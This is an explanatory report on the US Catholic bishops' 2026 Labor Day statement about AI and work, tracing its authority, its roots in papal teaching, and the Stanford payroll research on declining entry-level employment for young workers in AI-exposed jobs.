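# The US Catholic bishops' 2026 call to protect low-wage and young workers as AI changes work

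## What the bishops said, and who was speaking

On 1 September 2026 Archbishop Shelton Fabre of Louisville, Kentucky, published a statement of less than two pages on work and artificial intelligence (AI). The statement marked Labor Day, the US public holiday for workers, on 7 September. Fabre wrote as chairman of a committee of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), the body through which the country's Catholic bishops act together. *Labor Day Statement 2026* (Fabre, 2026) describes an economy in which young and low-wage workers struggle to find stability, and lists the risks that Pope Leo XIV sees in AI for workers. It calls for worker participation, transparency, accountability, retraining and the protection of good jobs.

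Christian (2026), in *Labor Day a call to build communion, equity amid challenges of AI*, covered the statement for OSV News, a Catholic news agency, on the day it was released. The phrase "US bishops urge safeguards" comes from Fraga (2026), *As AI shapes work, US bishops urge safeguards*, which the National Catholic Reporter published six days later, on Labor Day. Both halves of that headline are less precise than the statement.

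### The conference, its committee and the Labor Day tradition

A bishops' conference brings together the bishops of one country for joint work, but it does not govern them. Each bishop has charge of his own diocese under the pope. In *Apostolos suos* (1998), the letter that sets the rules for conferences, John Paul II insisted that their commissions and offices exist to help the bishops and must not take their place.

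Fabre chairs the USCCB's Committee on Domestic Justice and Human Development, which deals with poverty, health care, civil rights and criminal justice. Its mandate includes advocating for the poor in public policy. The committee's USCCB page lists nine bishops as members, including Fabre, and outside consultants such as the heads of Catholic Charities USA and the Catholic Health Association. One staff adviser handles labor policy, along with housing, hunger, farming, payday lending and trade. Pope Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on AI, in May 2026. Archbishop Paul Coakley, the conference's president, then announced that another committee, the Committee on Doctrine, would lead and coordinate the bishops' work on AI, Catholic Review reported.

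The bishops elected Fabre chair in November 2024, by 158 votes to 81, according to The Record's *Archbishop Fabre elected to chair USCCB Committee on Domestic Justice*. His three-year term began a year later. He had earlier led the conference's Ad Hoc Committee Against Racism, which is relevant to what his statement emphasizes.

The Labor Day statement goes back to Monsignor George Higgins, a priest who for decades was the American bishops' main adviser on labor. He was still writing it in 1990, when *On the New Condition of Labor* (Higgins, 1990) appeared with a note by Bishop James Malone crediting him with starting the tradition. According to Murphy (2008), in *Labor Day Statement 2008*, the chairman of the committee that works on economic issues later took over the task. The USCCB's archive of *Labor Day Statements* lists each one under its author's name. Occasionally a statement has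 two authors, as in 2024, when the chairmen for domestic justice and for migration issued it together (America, 2024).

### What authority the statement has

Church law is stricter than newspapers are about who may speak for a bishops' conference. Under John Paul II's 1998 rules, Catholics owe "religious respect" to a conference's doctrinal declaration only if every member bishop approves it, or if at least two-thirds approve it in full assembly and the Vatican then confirms it. A committee cannot issue such teaching, and the conference cannot delegate the power to do so. Outside the matters that Church law assigns to conferences, even the president may not act in the name of all the bishops unless they all consent. The theologian Joseph Komonchak wrote in America (2024) that only the full assembly can issue binding statements.

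In everyday practice, the bishops' statements also have different levels of authority. A pastoral letter needs the votes of two-thirds of all eligible bishops, or 180 of 269 in an example from USCCB staff. Drafts go out about a month ahead. When events move too fast for that, the assembly may review a statement by its president and express support for it. Such a text has the president's authority, not that of the whole body, according to the USCCB's *How to Cover the Catholic Church*, a guide for journalists.

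A committee chairman's statement ranks lower still. The USCCB's press release for the 2026 text, *Archbishop Fabre Encourages All To Be ‘Builders of Communion’*, attributes the words to Fabre alone and mentions no vote. By contrast, the assembled bishops issued the November 2025 special message on immigration. It was their first such message in 12 years, according to the Archeparchy of Pittsburgh's *Bishops issue pastoral message on immigration, elect USCCB secretary, approve ERDs*.

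So Fabre's statement doesn't bind Catholics to anything new. The teaching he repeats from the pope already has the pope's authority. When he describes hiring or job security, he is relying on researchers, and Catholics are as free as anyone else to disagree with him.

The headline's "US bishops urge" is shorthand, since an exact headline would have named Fabre, the committee chairman. The shorthand has some basis because the bishops chose him for this job, he writes "we" throughout, and Fraga makes clear in the article that he spoke as chairman.

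The bishops moved closer to a common position in the weeks that followed. On 16 September the conference's Administrative Committee, which acts as its board of directors, created an AI task force under Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, who also sits on Fabre's committee. Over a dozen bishops then went to Capitol Hill to ask members of Congress for safety guardrails on AI, according to the USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In November the full assembly approved new investment guidelines, under which the conference will encourage companies to support workers displaced by automation, according to the Associated Press's *US Catholic bishops’ new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026). The assembly also approved a message to the pope that mentions the task force, according to Smith's *In Baltimore,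 US bishops launch work on Church’s ‘construction sites’ of hope* (2026). Neither vote was on the Labor Day text, but the November guidelines are the best evidence that the US bishops as a body care about AI and jobs.

### The five paragraphs

Fabre opens with the idea that work is more than a way to earn a living, because through it people take part in God's creation. He then turns to the economy and does not mention AI until the seventh of the paragraph's nine sentences. He first describes conditions that he thinks the usual indicators hide. The economy is growing, yet hiring has slowed, most of all for people already out of work, and unemployment among Black workers remains high. About a quarter of the labor force earns low wages. Over half of these workers are people of color, and 72% of the group lack steady, secure jobs. Over 70% of Americans think that having children is unaffordable,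 up 13 points from a year earlier.

Fabre does not blame AI for any of this. He says many people worry that it will raise unemployment and leave fewer jobs that can support a family. He describes an effect that has already happened in only one sentence of the paragraph, where he writes that young people "have been the most impacted so far." He adds that they are also the most anxious about AI. The headline pairs "low-wage and young workers," which obscures a difference between Fabre's claims about the two groups. He says that low-wage workers have insecure jobs, which leaves them exposed to any shock, but he never says that AI has cost them work.

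The second paragraph summarizes the pope's teaching. Leo affirms what earlier popes taught about dignified work, just wages and unions, and adds that AI, despite its opportunities, could make an "anti-human" vision seem normal. He teaches that AI systems imitate human intelligence but cannot replace it, and that they cannot feel, love or receive God's grace. He also says the technology is not morally neutral, since it risks creating "new forms of exclusion." Most of this is philosophy and theology, which employment statistics cannot confirm or refute. It provides the argument's standard, that people must develop AI carefully enough that it serves the common good.

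The third paragraph covers the risks to workers, which Fabre lists in one sentence without ranking them or saying how likely they are. Four concern the quality of work: de-skilling (the loss of skill and discretion when a machine reduces a job to simple steps), surveillance, rigid and repetitive tasks, and reduced agency and creativity. Two others, unemployment and job insecurity, concern whether people have work. The last two, concentrated power and greater inequality, extend beyond individual workplaces. Fraga rendered Fabre's "unemployment" as "mass unemployment."

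He also says that AI depends on low-wage workers who are often hidden, endure harsh conditions and are caught in an exploitative supply chain. He presumably means data workers, who label data, rate AI answers and moderate content so that companies can build and run their systems. This harm comes from how companies make AI and is separate from AI's effect on other people's jobs. He ends the paragraph with the pope's call to design systems around the human person and not for performance alone, and says that a just economy is judged by whether growth is inclusive and the most vulnerable are protected.

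Fabre lists four "tasks" in one sentence of the fourth paragraph. The first is to ensure the just development of AI systems, "with worker participation, transparency and accountability." The others are to protect good jobs, to offer retraining where people need it, and to correct the imbalances of power that technology makes worse. He defines none of these terms. Worker participation usually means that workers have a say, directly or through unions, in whether and how an employer introduces a technology. But Fabre applies it to the development of AI systems, which happens mostly at technology companies and not at the warehouse or hospital that buys the product. He probably intends both, though the sentence doesn't make this clear, and a law on worker participation in developing AI would be quite different from one on its introduction in the workplace.

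In the rest of the paragraph, Fabre gives reasons for confidence. He writes that the Church has faced such a change before, when Pope Leo XIII answered the Industrial Revolution with the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* in 1891, and that much in *Economic Justice for All*, the US bishops' 1986 document on the economy, remains relevant. He then assigns a "shared responsibility" to the Church, the government, unions, civil society groups and corporations, without giving any of them a particular task. In the fifth paragraph, which is a single sentence, he asks readers to be "builders of communion" and to make sure that innovation benefits all.

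The word "safeguards" is the newspaper's. The closest Fabre comes to it is the encyclical's subtitle, which includes the phrase "safeguarding the human person." He names no bill, agency, deadline or sum of money, and he mentions government only as one partner among several, so even a legislator who agreed with him entirely would not know how to vote.

### What changed from 2025

Fabre's predecessor as chairman, Borys Gudziak, the Ukrainian Catholic archbishop of Philadelphia, had already devoted an entire Labor Day statement to AI. *Labor Day Statement 2025* (Gudziak, 2025) drew on *Antiqua et Nova*, an earlier Vatican document on AI, in warning that AI can de-skill and displace workers. Gudziak saw these risks at every level of employment, from customer service and entry-level jobs to white-collar professions, but gave no statistics. He called on the state to meet the challenges of AI with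 a "sound legal and regulatory framework" and asked for a social safety net. He also wanted workers to have a part in business and policy decisions, especially through unions and worker centers.

The 2026 statement repeats little of that in the same form. It does not ask for regulation or a safety net, and it describes unions as partners and as something popes have supported. Fabre adds transparency, accountability and retraining, as well as surveillance and the hidden workforce behind AI. Without a request for regulation, the newer statement is vaguer about what government should do, but the omission is hardly a retreat, since bishops were lobbying Congress for guardrails two weeks later.

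Gudziak had also named young people and low-wage earners before 2026, along with immigrant workers and farm laborers, as groups that suffer most when the economy is disrupted. Fabre listed young people first, left out immigrants and farm laborers, and added communities of color. His own record may partly explain these changes. In 2025, a permanent subcommittee for racial justice replaced the Ad Hoc Committee Against Racism, and the subcommittee's work falls under the committee that Fabre now chairs, according to the Archdiocese of Louisville's *Bishop Garcia Appointed Inaugural Chairman of Subcommittee* (2025).

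The tense also changed, from Gudziak's warning that workers "could lose their jobs" to Fabre's statement that young people have already felt the effect. Fabre had more to cite, because every source he uses on AI, in the version he cites, postdates the 2025 statement. That includes the encyclical, which replaces *Antiqua et Nova* as the main authority.

### What the footnotes cover

Six of the statement's eight footnotes refer to data, all in the first paragraph. For hiring and Black unemployment, Fabre cites an analysis of the June 2026 jobs figures by the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a Washington research group. His figure for insecure jobs among low-wage workers comes from Washington University's Center for Social Development (January 2026), and the share of those workers who are people of color comes from WorkRise, an initiative of the Urban Institute (October 2024).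 His figure on the cost of children comes from Brigham Young University's 2025 American Family Survey.

The other two data notes concern AI. For the claim that the young have been hit hardest, Fabre cites the November 2025 version of a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, which uses payroll records to measure employment. For their anxiety, he cites two opinion polls on what people expect and fear, one from Harvard's Institute of Politics (December 2025) and one from Quinnipiac University (March 2026).

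The two remaining footnotes, which support Fabre's second and third paragraphs, cite paragraphs of *Magnifica Humanitas*. His whole list of harms, from de-skilling to the conditions of data workers, therefore rests on the pope's teaching, and he cites no study for any of them. His fourth and fifth paragraphs have no footnotes, only two bracketed references to the encyclical, for "shared responsibility" and "builders of communion." He cites no source for the idea that worker participation, transparency or retraining would protect workers.

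## The Catholic teaching on work behind the statement

Catholic social teaching is the Church's moral teaching on economic and political life. Historians usually date it from the 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum*. Its newest major text is *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Pope Leo XIV signed on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. Fabre gives Leo's conclusions but skips several of the steps that lead to them. Those steps matter because a reader who rejects one may still accept the others.

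### The argument in the encyclical

Leo begins by treating work as part of a person's dignity, not only as a source of income (nos. 148, 149 and 154; Catholics cite encyclicals by numbered paragraph). The Vatican's earlier document on AI, *Antiqua et nova* (2025), quotes Pope Francis as saying that work also provides personal growth, healthy relationships, self-expression and a sense of shared responsibility for the world. A government can replace lost wages more easily than these other benefits.

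Leo teaches that people without jobs have no less dignity than anyone else. Dignity "is neither acquired nor earned," he writes in no. 53, and in no. 51 he warns against the idea that people must justify their worth by their output. Catholic Stand's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary on a Catholic website, treats these passages as central to the whole encyclical. Someone who loses a job therefore keeps their dignity but loses one of the main ways of living it out.

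If work exists for the worker, then the economy that organizes it does too. Leo applies this in no. 152, where he denies that profit can justify the systematic sacrifice of jobs. This principle restricts layoffs but doesn't ban them. It probably allows a firm to close a failing product line and let the staff go, but probably doesn't allow a firm to adopt a plan to replace people wherever software is cheaper, regardless of what happens to them. Most decisions about AI fall between these cases, and the principle alone won't settle them.

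Leo also argues in no. 104 against treating technology as neutral. Whoever designs a tool decides what it will count, what it will leave out and which goal it will pursue. The designers, as well as the users, can therefore do right or wrong. For example, scheduling software designed to minimize a store's labor costs will cut hours on slow afternoons. If its designers also have it count how often a worker's hours change from week to week, the same store will get a different schedule. The manager who installs the software doesn't make that choice and may not know that the designers did.

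If a tool carries its designers' priorities, people can judge its design morally as well as its use. This doesn't mean that AI is harmful, because designers can build in good priorities as well as bad ones. But Leo also grants in no. 98 that AI systems are "more 'cultivated' than 'built'" and that even their makers understand them only in part. Developers choose the training data and what to reward, but they don't choose everything a system learns, and it may favor outcomes that nobody picked. They are still answerable for what they release, but the idea that a tool carries its designers' priorities describes shift-scheduling software better than it describes a large language model.

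Leo concludes in nos. 109 and 162 that justice must shape the design of AI, not only repair its effects. He departs from a familiar argument in economics that companies should adopt whatever raises output most and governments can then tax the winners to compensate the losers. Compensation restores income, but if work is worth more to people than the income it provides, some of the loss remains. There is also no guarantee that governments will compensate the losers.

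### Where the teaching came from

The statement's argument about work is much older than AI. In *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII answered employers who held that any wage is fair if the worker freely agreed to it. He replied that labor is both personal and necessary. It is personal because a worker's strength is his own, and if that were all, he could accept any wage or even none. But it is also necessary because the poor can get what they need to live only by earning it, so they don't bargain freely. Leo concluded that wages must be enough to support a "frugal and well-behaved wage-earner," and that a worker who takes harsher terms out of need is "the victim of force and injustice."

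Leo XIII also defended unions. He argued that people have a natural right to form associations and that a state that forbids them contradicts the principle of its own existence. But he suspected that secret leaders ran many existing unions on unchristian lines, and he urged Catholic workers to form their own. He wanted workers' associations or boards to settle questions of hours and safety where possible, with the state as a backup. Fabre credits the popes with "support for labor unions," but that tradition began more guardedly than his summary suggests.

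Ninety years later John Paul II (1981), in *Laborem exercens*, returned to the conflict between labor and capital, or between the many who work and the few who own what they work with. He distinguished the objective side of work, which includes its technology, from the subjective side, which is the person working, and he put the person first. He wrote that technology is good "on condition that" the objective side does not dominate the subjective side and deprive workers of their dignity and rights. He called the mistake of reversing this priority "economism," which the website Our Catholic Faith explains as considering labor solely according to its economic purpose.

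John Paul II also ranked labor above capital because capital is an instrument that labor made. Machines, factories and tools all result from past human work. *Laborem exercens* calls the priority of labor "a postulate of the order of social morality" and applies it to communist economies as well as capitalist ones. The point about past work suits AI unusually well, since developers train their models on text that people wrote and on ratings that data workers supplied, though it doesn't establish how much anyone owes those people.

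The American bishops applied this tradition to their own country in 1986, after six years of work and by an overwhelming vote, as the Los Angeles Times' *Bishops Call for ‘Economic Justice’ in U.S* (1986) reported. In the USCCB's *Economic Justice for All* (1986), they proposed to judge any economic system "by what it does for and to people" and by whether it lets everyone take part. This is a stricter test than economic growth, because an economy can do a great deal for people by supplying cheap goods and still harm them at work. The bishops added participation because someone who is able and willing to work but can't find a job is shut out of something important, even if someone else pays the bills.

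They called full employment "the foundation of a just economy" and employment a basic right, partly because so few Americans own productive property that a job is the first line of defense against poverty. They also worried that automation was downgrading and displacing workers, and that too many of the new jobs were in low-paid fields such as sales, clerical work, cleaning and food service, with no path to better work. They blamed unemployment partly on inadequate help for workers displaced by new technology, which is close to what Fabre says about retraining 40 years later.

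In the 1986 letter, unlike in the 2026 statement, the bishops separated their moral principles from their policy proposals, said that the proposals carried less authority, and made them anyway. "The church's teachings cannot be left at the level of appealing generalities," they wrote.

*Antiqua et nova* extended this teaching to AI in January 2025. The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published it with Pope Francis's approval, Commonweal reported, so it ranks below an encyclical. In the document, the Vatican acknowledged that AI could raise productivity, create jobs and free workers for more inventive tasks. But it warned that if employers use AI to replace people rather than complement them, a few will gain while many grow poorer. It said AI in the workplace should assist human judgment, not replace it.

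### How the statement uses the encyclical

Fabre's two footnotes on *Magnifica Humanitas* list ten paragraph numbers. The numbers seem to follow the order of his sentences, so a reader can match most of his claims to a passage.

| Claim in the 2026 statement | Paragraph | What Leo discusses there |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks making an "anti-human" vision normal | no. 112 | A vision that equates fulfillment with "having more" |
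| AI is not morally neutral | no. 104 | The priorities that designers build into tools |
| AI risks "new forms of exclusion" | no. 102 | Decisions on jobs, credit and services that institutions leave wholly to automated systems |
| People must develop AI carefully | no. 110 | "Disarming" AI, which means freeing it from a race for ever-larger models and from monopoly control |
| De-skilling, surveillance, rigid tasks, less agency | no. 150 | The same harms, in a passage from *Antiqua et nova* |
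| Concentrated power | no. 108 | Data as a common good and not something to sell off |

The phrase "new forms of exclusion" has a narrower meaning in the encyclical than in the statement. Leo is writing about decisions made by software alone, such as denying an applicant an interview or a family a loan. Fabre applies the phrase to AI in general, right after a paragraph about slow hiring and anxious young people, so a reader could easily take it to mean exclusion from work altogether. People could be shut out of work without any automated decisions if companies stopped creating junior jobs, and hiring could be left to unaccountable software even when jobs were plentiful. The wider reading obscures the difference between these problems, which need different remedies.

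On no. 110, however, Fabre is milder than his source. Leo wants to end a competition among companies and states, while Fabre advises that AI be "carefully developed," which every AI company already claims to do.

The list of harms at work comes from no. 67 of the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova*. Leo reused the passage in no. 150, and Fabre keeps nearly the same order. The original passage gives a warning but also asserts as fact that AI "frequently forces workers to adapt to the speed and demands of machines." For support, the Vatican cited a 2019 speech by Pope Francis and his 2015 encyclical on the environment, *Laudato Si'*. Both predate the AI systems that most workplaces now use, and neither is a study of workplaces. Three Church documents in a row therefore make the claim, but following their notes back never leads to any measurements. The claim may well be true, but the evidence for it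 has to come from elsewhere, mainly from research on software that monitors and schedules workers.

The footnotes omit several important paragraphs of the encyclical. Fabre describes the hidden workers behind AI but doesn't cite nos. 173–179, where Leo discusses hidden labor at length. He also leaves out no. 152, on profit and jobs, which contains the encyclical's most demanding sentence for an employer, and no. 162, on justice in design. In no. 167, Leo cites the US bishops' own 1996 plan for ministry with young adults. Fabre doesn't mention this, which is odd in a statement about the young.

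### Whether the argument needs religious premises

Many of the officials, union leaders and executives to whom Fabre appeals don't share his faith. How much of the argument can they accept?

Nonbelievers can accept much of this teaching, because the popes have usually given both religious and nonreligious reasons for it. John Paul II held that people must work because the Creator commanded it and also because their own humanity requires it. Leo XIII quoted Genesis on the sweat of the brow, but his case for a living wage needs only a right to stay alive and the fact that most people can do so only by earning, both of which an atheist can accept.

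Fabre wants more than a living wage. He also objects to surveillance and dull, fragmented tasks, which can be bad even when the pay is good. A secular defense of meaningful work can start from the goods on Francis's list, such as growth, relationships and self-expression, since none of them depends on revelation. The bishops added some evidence in 1986, when they wrote that unemployment goes together with family quarrels, heavier drinking, divorce and infant mortality, and that few people get through a long spell of it without psychological damage, even when they have enough money. If that is right, people get something from a job besides income, whatever they believe about God.

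The secular version is weaker in one respect, because it makes the value of work depend on what work does for people, and many jobs do little beyond paying them. A cashier who finds friends, skill and purpose outside the store might reasonably prefer a shorter week or a monthly payment to a better-designed checkout, and a liberal state should hesitate to tell her she is wrong. Fabre calls work "a form of participation in God's creation," which gives him a reason to value it whatever she prefers. The disagreement hardly affects what he asks for, since worker participation, transparency and retraining all make sense on secular grounds. It would matter far more if AI could do most paid work and people had to decide whether to keep jobs going for their own sake.

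### Whether the teaching assumes jobs that AI may remove

That possibility is the basis of Catholic Stand's criticism of Leo's chapter on work. Catholic Stand accepts what he says about wages, unemployment and the dignity of workers but objects that these are "the categories of 1891 and 1981." Those categories assume that people normally work in paid jobs, and AI puts that assumption in doubt. In its view, Leo defends the worker's place in the economy without imagining an economy that no longer needs most human labor.

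The older texts largely support this. Leo XIII argued for a living wage on the premise that the poor can live only by working. The USCCB's 1986 letter treats employment as a right partly because so few people own anything that produces income. If AI made most labor unnecessary, a right to a just wage would help only the people who still had jobs, and they would have little bargaining power.

Still, the charge is too sweeping. John Paul II began his 1981 encyclical by noting the spread of automation, and he reported that many experts expected new conditions to change work as much as the industrial revolution had. In no. 154 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo calls for rethinking work and citizenship, which he would have no reason to do if he took today's jobs for granted. But that call doesn't provide an alternative to wages, and Leo's critic is right to want one.

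Catholic Stand instead offers a theology of labor drawn from Genesis, where God places the first human in a garden to till and keep it, before there are any wages. Work in that sense includes care, stewardship and worship, and it would continue even if paid employment ended. This theology helps answer how people could live well without jobs, but it wouldn't replace their lost income.

If AI turns out to do most of the work, Catholic teaching on ownership is a better guide to how people should get an income than the teaching on wages. Leo XIII wanted the law to help as many people as possible become owners, and thought this would narrow the gulf between rich and poor. John Paul II proposed "associating labour with the ownership of capital, as far as possible," so that each person could see himself as part-owner of the great workbench that everyone shares. Leo XIV extends the idea that the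 world's goods are meant for everyone to patents, algorithms and data. These passages suggest that if income moves from wages to the owners of AI systems, more people should be owners. The popes didn't work out how to do this, and a small shareholding would replace very little of a salary. Fabre doesn't mention ownership, even though he asks for the correction of power imbalances.

### The objection from the market

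Other Catholics think the teaching underrates markets. American laypeople organized this criticism in the 1980s through a commission led by William Simon, a former Treasury secretary, and Michael Novak, a Catholic writer known for defending capitalism. The commission followed the bishops' letter through its drafts. Its report on the final draft, *Liberty and Justice for All*, commended the bishops for improving on the first version and noted that many of the commission's points, particularly on the family, now appeared in the text.

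The USCCB letter summarizes the purest form of the free-market case, which holds that owners, workers and consumers pursuing their enlightened self-interest will produce the most liberty, prosperity and fairness, and that the economy is so delicate that attempts to improve it usually backfire. The bishops rejected this view as extreme, along with the demand to abolish private property and the profit motive. Their reply answers people who oppose all intervention, but few critics go that far.

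A more careful critic would accept Leo's goals but doubt his means. An employer who can't easily cut a job later will be more cautious about creating it. That caution would mostly hurt applicants without a track record, so rules that protect existing jobs from AI could harm the young people whom Fabre puts first. Slower adoption of AI could also keep prices higher, which would hurt the poor most. The critic can also cite the founding text, in which Leo XIII held private property "sacred and inviolable," warned against excessive taxation, and wanted to avoid "undue interference" by the state in wages and hours.

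The same text has a good answer to some of this. Leo XIII saw that an agreement between unequal parties can be unjust even when both sign it. A worker who accepts constant surveillance because every warehouse in town uses it is in much the same position as the laborer of 1891. Cheaper goods also do little for someone with no paycheck, and the gains from AI don't automatically reach workers. The Vatican warned in 2025 that the few companies controlling AI could keep most of the value it creates, leaving less even for the businesses that use it.

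The point about hiring is harder to answer, and moral principles can't settle it. The bishops acknowledged in 1986 that moral values "do not dictate specific solutions" and that sound policy depends on accurate information. Economists are better placed to judge whether a given protection helps workers or keeps newcomers out. Much also depends on what Fabre means by protecting good jobs. The market objection is strong against preserving today's jobs unchanged, but much weaker against helping people into new ones. The USCCB leaned toward the second approach in 1986, when it called the creation of new jobs with adequate pay and decent conditions the most urgent priority of domestic economic policy.

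## Young workers and the decline in entry-level hiring

Fabre cites one study for his claim that young people "have been the most impacted so far." *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Fabre cited this version even though the three Stanford researchers had released a revision on 12 August 2026, before he published his statement. In the revision, they report a wider gap but are more cautious about what caused it.

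### The payroll study

ADP runs payroll for US firms with more than 26 million workers. In the revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used only firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They kept the set of firms fixed because a large new ADP customer would otherwise look like a burst of hiring.

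The main advantage of these records is their size. In the 2025 version, the sample included at least 250,000 workers aged 22 to 25 every month. The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, reaches about 50,000 employed people of all ages, so it includes very few young workers in any one occupation.

The researchers then ranked occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up. Their main measure starts from O*NET, a US database that breaks each occupation down into tasks. Other researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rate each task's exposure to language models, and checked its ratings against human ones. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks. Software developers and customer service representatives score high and nursing aides score low. Receptionists, bank tellers and bookkeeping clerks also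 score fairly high, so high exposure isn't limited to well-paid technology jobs.

A high score doesn't mean that an employer uses AI. It also doesn't mean that faster work leads to fewer jobs, since a firm with lower costs may win more business and hire more people. The researchers therefore also used the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. It separates requests in which people hand a task over to Claude from those in which they work on it with Claude. The index covers actual use, but only of Claude.

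The main result is an employment gap of about 19% between two groups of young workers. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other group (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

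AI-exposed occupations lost 11% of their young workers, not 19%. The rest of the gap comes from growth in other occupations, which may have had its own causes. In the 2025 version, employment as health aides was rising faster among young people than among older workers. If hospitals and care homes hired more young aides because they had more patients, the gap would widen even if AI had no effect.

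The comparison with older workers is more convincing. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, so a slump in those occupations would not by itself explain the decline among young workers.

Young workers make up under 10% of the sample, so the fall in their employment barely affected the total. Employment at these firms grew about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no widespread job displacement as the first of their six findings. Across all occupations, whatever their exposure to AI, employment of young workers fell about 2%, while it grew in every older age group. The exposed occupations had employed 57% of young workers, so an 11% fall there lowered their total employment by about 6 percentage points, and growth in the other occupations offset about 4 of those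 points.

### Why 13%, 16% and 19% do not form a series

News reports and speeches have used three figures from this study. The first version, in August 2025, gave a relative decline of 13%. The November version, which Fabre cites, gave 16%, and the latest gives 19%. The first two figures measure something different from the third, so together they don't show a steady worsening.

The 13% and the 16% come from a regression, a statistical model that separates the influence of several factors. It compared more and less exposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month, so if a firm lost a big contract and stopped hiring everyone, that loss would not affect the estimates. The 19% comes from headcounts with no such adjustment. By that measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in about a year.

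The researchers changed their headline measure partly because the new one requires no modeling choices. The older measure has also become less reliable. After improving how they matched job titles to occupations and filling in missing ones, they reran the August 2025 model with its original rules for choosing firms. The estimate for the most exposed fifth fell to less than half its original size and was no longer statistically significant, while the estimate for the next fifth held up. The bishops' footnote leads to a figure from the part of the analysis that has since weakened most, although the simpler pattern has grown stronger.

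In 2025 the authors wrote that exposure to AI "did not meaningfully predict" how young workers fared before ChatGPT. But in 2026 they reported that the more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before then, especially during the pandemic.

### Why firms might stop hiring beginners

The payroll records point to less hiring of young workers rather than more dismissals. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen in both the occupations most exposed to AI and those least exposed, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed. If firms were replacing young staff with software, departures should have risen. The difference between the two groups appeared in hiring rates.

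This kind of harm is hard to see because firms don't announce the jobs they decide not to advertise, and an applicant who gets no reply can't know whether AI was a factor. The harm also complicates Fabre's request to protect good jobs, since rules against dismissals would do little for people who were never hired.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces what they call codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach from books, better than it replaces tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. New graduates mostly bring codified knowledge, such as accounting rules or the syntax of a programming language, and language models are good at this because they learn from text. Experienced staff also have tacit knowledge, such as knowing which client will object to a late change. A firm with AI may then need fewer juniors to draft and check documents, while a senior employee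 who can judge the drafts becomes more useful.

Cutting back on new hires is also the easiest way for a firm to shrink, because it avoids severance pay and bad feeling. The 2025 version adds an older economic problem, that a firm pays to train a beginner who may then leave for a competitor. Juniors used to cover part of that cost by doing routine work. If AI does that work, nothing offsets the cost of training them, and each firm would prefer that another firm train them. Eventually, all the firms would run short of experienced people.

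The best evidence for this mechanism comes from how people use AI. The researchers compared occupations by the share of Claude use in which people handed tasks over to the model. Among workers aged 22 to 25, an increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) in this share was associated with about 10% lower employment growth. The figure was about 4% for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. In occupations where people mostly worked with the model, young workers showed no clear decline, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. A general slump in office work wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

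Their direct test of codified and tacit knowledge is weaker. They had a language model score more than 7,500 job titles from 1 to 10 on each kind of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs with high codified scores, and older workers' employment grew faster in jobs with high tacit scores. But codified knowledge is largely what schools teach, so the scores overlap with education. Once the researchers controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the result for codified knowledge was no longer statistically significant, though the result for older workers still was.

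Base salaries have so far followed similar paths in jobs more and less exposed to AI, including starting salaries for young hires. Employers may be slow to change pay, or some effects may cancel each other out. The pay records also leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in many of the exposed occupations.

### Interest rates, remote work and education

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) shows that exposed young workers fell behind, but not that AI caused this, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen repeatedly acknowledge. On whether AI is causing the changes, they write in their summary, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively." Other economists have proposed several rival causes, and the revised paper tests most of them.

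The table shows how the gap changes when the researchers allow for each one. It compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, so the numbers differ slightly from the 19%. The ranges, based on the paper's standard errors, show how much chance could have shifted each estimate.

| What the researchers allowed for | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
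| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet raised the possibility that higher interest rates explain the decline in entry-level hiring in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), a working paper for the Economic Innovation Group. US rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing makes firms hire less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Allowing for rate sensitivity doesn't change the estimate, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. They concede that their measure of rate sensitivity comes from events before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing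 industries, so it could miss the effect of higher rates on office work.

William Rodgers and Alice Kassens at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis take the related view that the economy is in a "low-hire, low-fire" phase, in which people with jobs keep them and people looking for their first job suffer. This explains well why young workers do worse than older ones, but it is a weaker explanation for why young people in exposed occupations do so much worse than other young people. Graduates start work later, which makes those aged 22 to 25 in professional jobs unusually dependent on current hiring. But the Stanford team found a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where the difference in when people start work mostly disappears.

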